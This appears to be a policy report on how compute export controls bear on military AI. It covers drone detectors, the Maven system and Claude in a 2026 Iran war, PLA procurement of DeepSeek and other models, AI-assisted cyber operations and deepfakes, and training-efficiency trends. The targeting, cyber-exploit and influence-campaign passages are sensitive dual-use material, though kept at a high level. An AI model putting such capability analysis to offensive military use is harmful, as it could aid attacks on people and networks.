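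Developers could also produce artificial training pictures from ordinary 3D scenes of the kind that game designers make. Gupta and colleagues used such a scene of a destroyer, but only to evaluate their model. Image-generating models might add more variety, though a realistic picture of a radar can still be wrong in details that matter to a detector.

Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student at the task. Specialised models have done well on Ukraine's drone footage, so the best teacher for recognising vehicles from the air may be a larger specialised detector rather than a frontier language model. A frontier model would be more useful as a teacher for tasks that involve language or general knowledge.

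A drone could also carry a larger model. A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text, so an operator could tell the drone to look for fuel trucks near a damaged bridge even if no one had trained a detector for that scene. A version with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an Orin module with 8 gigabytes of memory. If the model turns each picture into 500 tokens, it needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP to process one, a hundred times as much as the medium-sized detector. An edge processor might manage a few pictures a second at best. That is enough to search for a target but too slow to steer towards a moving one, so the drone would still need a small model for the final approach.

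The drones that CSIS and Bondar describe in detail rely on detectors and trackers, so vision-language models have not yet been shown to be useful in this war. If they prove useful, drones will depend more on data-centre chips than they do now, but mainly for training. Training a model with as much compute as Qwen3-8B would take 2,000 H100s about 25 days. A large Chinese internet company could do that, but a drone workshop could not come close, so it would need such a company, or a foreign one, to keep publishing its models. If they all stopped, the workshop could keep using the last version it had downloaded, and would fall behind only as newer models improved.

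## Military tasks that use large models or large clusters

A headquarters can use as many chips as its owner can buy, unlike a drone, which is limited to the chip it can carry. Much headquarters work is also reading, writing and planning, which the small networks on drones cannot do. The best-documented example of a large model used for headquarters work is the US armed forces' use of Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war with Iran.

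### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

Military staff used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. The system gathers intelligence on one map and lets a commander plan and order a strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as was possible without it.

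Most of this process does not need a language model. Vision models search satellite images and drone video and mark possible targets, which analysts check. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack each target by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks from the ranked options, orders the attack and watches the result on video.

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS describes two main things a language model adds to Maven. Users can ask the system questions and request possible courses of action in ordinary language, and the model can search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also ask for lists of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations.

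Some press reports gave Claude a larger role. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays accounts from the Guardian and the Washington Post of generative AI selecting targets and planning strikes at scale. Forecast International, in *AI in Iran* (2026), considers it a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, because Maven as a whole matters more. The commentator benvanroo points out in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that Maven had its own models for images and for extracting names from text years before Claude was added.

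Evidence from exercises supports the sceptics. In 2023 and 2024 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Nearly all of these exercises took place before Claude reached classified networks. Much of the gain probably came from connecting databases, which takes little computing power. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that before the system existed his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

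Public estimates of what the language model adds are weak. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind these figures. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims a bigger improvement. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, which would cut about 4,000 hours of work to four (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But Sankar is describing his own company's product, and his figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the language model contributed.

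It is also unknown which steps Claude performed in the war, how often officers followed its suggestions, and whether it made the strikes more accurate or only faster. These questions matter most for the American strike on a school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. If an outdated record of the building's use caused the strike, as benvanroo suspects, a more capable language model might not have helped.

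### The switch away from Claude

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some idea of how much Maven depended on Claude. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When the Pentagon renegotiated Anthropic's contract in 2026, the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

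In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. He listed xAI, OpenAI and Google as suppliers, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

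Both men have reasons to play down any disruption. Even if they are right, the switch shows only that Maven did not depend on one company, because the Pentagon mostly replaced one frontier model with others. A better test would have been to give users a two-year-old model and see what they could no longer do, but there is no public record of anyone trying this. The use of Nemotron suggests that some of the work runs well enough on a less capable model, though Sankar did not say which work.

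Michael thinks being near the frontier matters. He called it a mistake to have relied on one model, because its developer might have fallen behind and left American forces with something "suboptimal". But one official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription, because the Pentagon's chatbot platform did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. Those restrictions would slow the official down however good the model was.

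Maven's tasks therefore differ in how much they depend on frontier models. Finding targets in images does not need one. Maven would probably be worse at answering questions and looking for patterns across thousands of detections without one, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much worse. The US government expects the system to be useful, since its 2027 defence budget requests $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform.

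### What the PLA has asked for

The evidence about the PLA is different because it shows what Chinese units wanted to buy, but little about what they use. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves. They did not count the requests for each task because many were too vague or covered several tasks.

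Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking objects, especially ships and submarines. Vision models and sensor fusion can do much of this, often with small networks. Other requests would need large models. One unit wanted to combine "large foundation models" for video, images, speech, text and code, and another wanted a language model to search the internet for information about the people it hoped to influence. Several asked for software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data.

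The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. An RFP does not show that a supplier delivered a working system or that soldiers adopted it. Most of the budgets were small, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The dataset contains no classified documents and no major weapons, and it ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that any PLA unit could download.

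Later notices name particular models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several. Two committees of the US House of Representatives published more in November 2026, and Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises them.

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to adapt for use on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | Prokerala |
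| March 2025 | Cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | Command and control of an "unmanned cluster" | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen | Prokerala |
| May 2026 | Writing software and building agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Prokerala |

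Several of these notices require the model to run on the PLA's own network, in one case without internet access. The PLA therefore needs models that it can download or obtain directly from a Chinese company. This limits its systems to the quality of the models that Chinese laboratories provide, which supports McFaul and Bresnick's view that slowing the laboratories would slow the PLA.

Cheung and Lau come closest to showing adoption, because they found contracts, which are better evidence than requests. They found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. One of these companies was 100 Trust, a firm from Shanxi province whose machines run mainly on Huawei processors. But Cheung and Lau found only dozens of documents that named DeepSeek over six months, on a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

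### Translation and intelligence summaries

The PLA's requests for language work are mostly routine. CSET found units asking for rapid translation of Ukrainian and English documents, live translation of audio and video, recognition of foreign leaders' voices, and automatic weekly and monthly reports. American staff do similar work on the Pentagon's platform. One official has told subordinates to run every document through AI at least once before bringing it in.

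Summarising and translating documents depend little on frontier models. A model that summarises a report gets its facts from the report, so it matters less that a small model stores fewer facts in its parameters. The PLA can also keep human translators to check important passages. For ordinary documents, the PLA would therefore mainly have to pay more people if it lacked the best model.

Intercepted conversations are harder to summarise because they are full of slang, code words and half-finished sentences. A model that misinterprets them produces a worse summary, possibly without anyone noticing. Summarising hundreds of contradictory reports is harder still, because the model has to assess which are reliable. Models below the frontier do both tasks worse.

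### Planning and control of unmanned vehicles

Military planning includes many calculations that software handled long before language models. To assign 1,000 weapons to 1,000 targets at the lowest total cost, for example, the standard algorithm takes on the order of 1,000^3, or a billion, operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Real plans are much more complicated, since aircraft need fuel and must stay out of each other's way, but conventional software can handle many of these constraints too.

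A language model is useful for the parts of a task that people express in words, such as turning a commander's intention into a list of tasks, suggesting options, and explaining a plan to the officers who have to carry it out. The DeepSeek system for an "unmanned cluster" presumably works this way, with the large model assigning jobs and small models on board flying the vehicles. An earlier request in CSET's collection was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles, which did not obviously need a language model.

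Errors are more dangerous in planning than in translation, because a confident but foolish plan may be worse than none. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy complained that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Chinese defence institutes also reported that its response times varied, that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests used too few cases to be reliable.

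Planning is another military task that a stronger model would probably do better. But no public test seems to compare the military plans of frontier models with those of older ones. A peacetime army would probably also struggle to run a convincing test, because how good a plan is depends on what the enemy does.

### Software and influence campaigns

The PLA's May 2026 notice is the clearest sign that the PLA wants to use large models to write its software. The Pentagon is also interested, and Michael has praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding. Neither the government nor its contractors have said whether AI writes any of Maven's code.

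Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for Reuters and found military researchers training their own models on the outputs of American ones. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a 2025 paper from the PLA's Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare. The unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the finished system could run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was a fairly old model, dating from 2022, and OpenAI had released much better ones by 2025.

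Lacking a frontier model only raises the cost of writing short pieces of code, because a programmer can correct a weaker model's mistakes. The loss is greater on a long job that an agent does by itself, because an early error can spoil everything built on it and the agent may not notice. In DeepSeek's own results, for example, the smaller V4-Flash falls behind V4-Pro on the most complex multi-step work.

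Influence campaigns depend less on frontier models. CSET found a request for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, swap faces in videos, and generate artificial scenes with speech. Other units asked for portable deepfake equipment, including for use in Tibet, and for tools that model how information spreads through a social network. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the defence industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's 2024 range, to create training data for monitoring social media.

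A modest model can write thousands of social media posts, and a human editor can improve the few that matter. It is harder to get real people to read the posts and to keep platforms from deleting the accounts. Lacking a frontier model therefore mostly makes a campaign more expensive. Convincing video takes more computing power than text, but unlike a battlefield system, which has to work all the time, a video model needs to produce only a few good fakes.

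### Cyber operations

Breaking into a well-defended network is the military task most likely to fail without one of the newest models. The attacker has to map the network, find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to get in), move from one computer to another and avoid detection. If any step fails, the operation may achieve nothing.

A small difference between models can therefore have a large effect. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, each of which has to succeed, and the chance of success is the same at every step:

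| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.90^20 = 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.95^20 = 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.99^20 = 82 percent |

Real attacks are less rigid, because an agent can notice a mistake and try something else, or start again. A model that succeeds 12 percent of the time has a better than 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An attacker who is developing an exploit on a private copy of the target's software can make all these attempts without being noticed, so extra chips can partly replace a better model here. Inside the target's network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get another.

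If defenders use the latest AI models to search their own software and repair the flaws they find, they will already have fixed most of what an attacker could find with last year's model. Cyber operations differ in this way from translation, where a model that was good enough last year is still good enough. In a contest between two advanced states, the attacker's model has to keep up with the defender's.

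Evaluations in 2026 show how quickly the best models have improved at cyber tasks. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) describes tests of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory on the US Entity List. An American frontier developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

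The two committees want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the technical findings come from others. The comparison covers only exploit building, which is one stage of an attack, and a model that matches Mythos Preview at that stage may still be worse at staying hidden for months inside a foreign power grid. The result also means that the PLA can now download a capability that was confined to an American laboratory in the spring, so any given level of skill may depend heavily on frontier models, but only for a short time.

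Attacks on weaker targets do not require a frontier model, although a better model saves time and skilled labour. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Many organisations take weeks to install security updates, so an older model can attack them through flaws that are already public.

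There is no public evidence that the PLA has used a language model in a live attack. The DeepSeek notice was for a cyber range, where personnel practise on isolated computers. McFaul and Bresnick date it to March 2025, but Prokerala reports a notice from 10 July with the same phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The PLA may therefore have advertised the project twice.

The House committees also found that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but they do not say in their public report what the visitors discussed. If the PLA gets models directly from Zhipu, it may have access to versions the company has not published.

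### The hardware needed to run a large model

A model's memory requirement sets the minimum hardware. To run quickly, the model has to fit into the memory of the chips:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes (70 × 16 ÷ 8). It fits on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, such as H100s. Engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, the model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single workstation card with 48 gigabytes, which a military could buy from an ordinary computer dealer.

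The largest models need a server. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A standard server with eight H200 GPUs has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits with about 450 gigabytes to spare. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, much less than a single modern air-defence missile. Price would hardly stop an army that wants one copy of a near-frontier model for one headquarters.

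Each conversation uses some of the spare memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes. For a 70-billion-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3, these results take about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2.6 gigabytes. Two H100s have 20 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for seven such conversations at once. A single document of 100,000 tokens would need 33 gigabytes and would not fit.

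DeepSeek's engineers reduced this problem by compressing the stored results to about 70 kilobytes per token. In principle, the H200 server could then hold around 800 conversations of 8,000 tokens at once. This is one reason DeepSeek's models suit a military that is short of chips.

For a large organisation, the number of calculations soon matters more than memory. CSIS infers that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, from an earlier count of 20,000 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Suppose a Chinese equivalent had as many, each giving the system 50 tasks a day. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If an H100 sustains 10^14 operations a second in inference, a quarter of the speed assumed earlier for training, the requirement looks like this:

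| What the model does for each task | Tokens per task | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a direct answer | 500 | About 17 |
| Reasons at length before answering | 10,000 | About 340 |
| Works as an agent, with many steps | 300,000 | About 10,300 |

The token counts are rough, and the table assumes that the work is spread evenly over the day. In a crisis everyone would want answers at once, which could multiply the computing power needed several times. An agent that checks a supply list may finish in 20,000 tokens, while one that searches a large program for security flaws may use many millions.

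Running agents for all 80,000 users would take about as many chips as several large Chinese internet companies each hold in H200s. The PLA could use fewer chips by running a smaller model for easy tasks or limiting agents to the most important staff, so a shortage would make some work slower or worse without stopping it.

### Heavy computing without frontier models

Some military work needs many chips but not a frontier model. The usual example is analyzing satellite images, which are collected faster than people can review them. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

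A small detector can do the first search of satellite images with little computing power. If a company's satellites photograph 4 million square kilometres a day at half a metre per pixel, the medium-sized YOLOv8 network needs about 3 × 10^18 FLOP to search all of it. One H100 working at a tenth of its training speed would finish in just under a day. Searching ten years of such images would take 100 chips about a month.

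If the military wants more than boxes drawn around vehicles, it could use a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which needs about a hundred times as much computation per picture as the small detector. Searching the same ten-year archive with this model would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month, and analysts might want to repeat the search for each new question. A military with fewer chips could run the small detector first, then run the larger model only on the interesting pictures. This would save most of the computation but miss some things.

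Ocean surveillance also produces a lot of data. To find a submarine, a navy has to know how the sea normally sounds and how temperature and salt bend the sound. CSET found PLA requests to map underwater noise, salinity and temperature, and some that asked for storage and computing resources to support this work. Forecasting the sea and weather is a related task. Huawei trained its Pangu-Weather model on 192 Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips from 2017. The trained model produces a global forecast in seconds on one chip, but it learned from decades of weather records that conventional supercomputers had processed.

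Weapons simulation uses the most computing power of these tasks. To maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 AMD processors that performs about 1.7 × 10^18 64-bit operations a second. But American scientists designed nearly all the warheads now in the US arsenal by the early 1990s, on computers slower than a modern laptop. They could check their designs with nuclear tests, which the United States and China have both since stopped. Without tests, better simulation gives designers more confidence in a new design, so with less computing power they have to guess more and take longer to develop it.

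The PLA's public requests for simulation are on a much smaller scale. In July 2024 a unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about six weeks on 10,000 processor cores. A year later another unit requested a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could be for modelling weapons. The H20 would be a poor choice for detailed physics simulations because it is slow at 64-bit arithmetic. It would suit a language model that plays the enemy commander in a war game, or a neural network that imitates a slower simulation.

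## How long a compute limit holds back a capability

The compute that a task needs falls as developers find better methods. How long a fixed limit on compute delays a capability depends on how fast that requirement falls, and on whether a military needs a model that is good enough for the job or one that is better than its enemy's.

### How fast training becomes cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this decline from 1,324 test scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They first placed all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the developer's methods:

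capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Models in one family share their methods and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives an estimate of k. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

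If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years (10^26 ÷ 6^2). The requirement will fall below 10^25 FLOP after about 1.3 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 6).

More efficient methods can also weaken limits on chips. The 760 or so H100s that Chinese customers may use at one foreign data centre without a licence would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, by the end of 2028 the same chips could achieve the same result in about three and a half months.

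The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used. When they looked only at the most efficient models of each period, their central estimate rose to ninefold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold.

The rate also describes general language ability, measured on benchmarks that lean towards maths and reasoning, and it may not hold for military tasks. Compute requirements fell much more slowly for recognising objects in photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train a network to a fixed standard on this task halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

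| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after two years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Image classifiers (Hernandez and Brown) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 3 times | Older estimate for language models | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 year |

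Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the computing power needed for sonar, targeting or campaign planning is falling. Progress there could be slower, because far fewer researchers work on these problems and the data is secret. A better way to train language models would not solve a navy's shortage of recordings of enemy submarines.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips improve enough each year for a dollar to buy about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. A buyer limited to older chips misses much of that gain but can still use better AI methods.

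### Smaller models, downloads and distillation

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) tracked how large a finished model had to be to pass a given average score on six tests. He used public leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open-weight language models and took the 25th percentile by size among the models that passed, so the measure reflects one of the smaller models. The size needed for an average of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

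Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to these tests, so high scores could overstate how useful the models are. The standard was also modest, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 percent. The newest Llama models in his data date from December 2024, so the year he measured was probably 2024.

A smaller model needs less hardware to run, though it doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two H100s, while a 7-billion-parameter one fits on a gaming card or, if compressed, on a drone's edge processor. A tenfold reduction in model size can therefore move a task from BIS-controlled chips to uncontrolled ones.

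Open weights shorten the delay further. A limit on training holds only until the first capable developer anywhere publishes its model.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of answers takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/15,000 of the compute for the original training run calculated earlier. The company that owns the better model supplies the compute to generate the answers, and export controls don't restrict its access to the chips it uses.

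Distillation requires a student that is already a fairly strong model, and the student picks up only the skills that the questions cover. The teacher's owner can also close the accounts of customers it suspects of distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because such models get part of their ability from compute that someone else used. The real decline may therefore be faster than sixfold for a country trying to catch up.

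### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives figures on how well successive Claude models predict text. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

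Kaplan attributes this more to better methods than to extra compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came mostly from what Anthropic did after that stage.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government withdrew in November, set a compute threshold for its controls on model weights. The disclosure implies that, had the rule been in force, these controls would have missed most of the year's Claude models, though they might still have covered the strongest. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter points out that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations.

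Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss strong models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company has argued since June that regulation of large developers' models should start at 10^25 FLOP. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, which makes the advice a little more credible, although the company also benefits from looking efficient. At the sixfold annual rate, cutting a threshold tenfold keeps it useful for about 1.3 more years.

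Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

A limit on the size of a single training run can therefore become useless while a shortage of chips still slows a laboratory down. Several Chinese internet companies each hold about 10,000 H200s, enough to complete one final training run of 10^26 operations in nine or ten months if the chips did nothing else. It may be harder to find spare chips for all the failed experiments that teach a laboratory how to make the run worthwhile.

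### Strong models trained on permitted chips

Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024, on H20s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the export rules. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, learned this from Tencent's published notes and worked out from the code how the company got the most from the chips.

Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which is faster and saves memory. Software called DeepSpeed divided the model among many chips, which sent data to one another without going through each server's main processor. The H20 chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the usual H100, so Tencent needed fewer chips to hold the model.

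Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, which uses 52 billion parameters for each token, on about 7 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training compute comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a seventeenth of the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out four months earlier. Hunyuan-Large matched or beat the Llama model on several benchmarks.

Gupta and colleagues regard this as a sign that hardware controls are futile, but they underestimate how much slower the H20 is than the H100. They say it has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its 16-bit speed is less than a sixth of the H100's. If both chips sustain the same share of their rated speed, Tencent would have needed about 5,000 H20s to finish the run in twelve weeks, compared with 750 H100s. The controls made the run more expensive, but Tencent was large enough to afford it. Hunyuan-Large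 also competed with other open-weight models rather than with the best closed ones.

DeepSeek had better hardware. It reported training V3, the base model for R1, in just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Like the A800, the H800 had full processing speed but slower data links, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote software that let the chips calculate while waiting for data.

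V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10^10 chip-seconds, which means each H800 sustained about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. That is not far below the figure assumed here for an H100, so the H800's slower links reduced training speed very little.

DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at $5.6 million, but said this left out earlier research and experiments. The V3 case is mostly evidence that BIS limited the wrong property of the chip. BIS corrected that within about a year, but DeepSeek already had its H800s by then.

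### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States has limited computer exports to China by performance before. In the 1990s it set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and repeatedly raised it because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. In 1999 Apple joked about the rules in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding a Macintosh supposedly too powerful to export.

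The policy analyst James Lewis, a critic of the present chip controls, argues in *H200* that the threshold was weak because it needed constant updating to keep up with what foreigners could buy anyway, and because buyers could get round it by linking weaker machines. He adds that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

Tencent linked weaker chips in the same way, using the H20. The comparison is less close for thresholds. Many companies sold fast processors in the 1990s, so a fixed threshold would soon have blocked exports of office computers. Few companies can make today's best AI chips, so BIS could leave its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 while chips elsewhere improved. But the H200 policy of January 2026, which allows case-by-case review up to a TPP of 21,000, looks rather like another rise in the MTOPS limit.

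### How far behind Chinese models are

A recent Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimates that Chinese open-weight models trail American models by four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. The Zhipu model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits did so about five months later.

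China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) measures the gap in performance and puts it at about 3 percent. An average like that can hide large differences on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. It did not gain full control over what the program did next on any of them, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

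The same testers also ran the models on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to cross. Kimi K3 got all the way through in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

These comparisons usually leave out models that American laboratories have not released. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released, scored 179.4. That difference is larger than the gain from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August. Chinese developers cannot distil internal models because they have no way to query them, so the true lag is probably longer than the lag measured against released models.

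The lag also does not show how much the chip controls contribute to it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own compute, staff and data from what they get from the United States, for example through distillation and smuggled chips. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and would be relatively easy to reduce. If they are right, four months is the lag with American help, and blocking that help could lengthen it even if the chip threshold stayed the same.

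### Why the leader may stay ahead

Supporters of the controls reasonably argue that better methods don't make compute limits obsolete, because everyone who learns a method benefits from it. Suppose an American company trains with 10^26 FLOP and a Chinese one with 10^25, and both learn a method that gets six times as much from each FLOP. Their runs are then equivalent to 6 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. Both models are better, but the American one is still trained with ten times the compute.

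The figures from Ho and colleagues convert that ratio into time. Training with a tenth of the compute lowers a model's score on their capability scale by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. The leading models gain about 0.55 points a year, so a developer with that much compute would be about eight months behind. The highest and lowest values of k from the three Llama families give a range of six to ten months. This is close to the estimated lag of Chinese models, although the agreement may be partly coincidence.

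A developer whose compute never grows gains only about 0.3 points a year, all from better methods, so it falls another 0.25 points, or more than five months, further behind each year. A chip limit that actually froze China's computing power would therefore widen the gap even as Chinese models improved.

The leader may also benefit more from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. More compute also allows more experiments, and so more discoveries. If AI systems take over much of this research, as McCandlish expects, the company with the most chips can run the most AI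 researchers.

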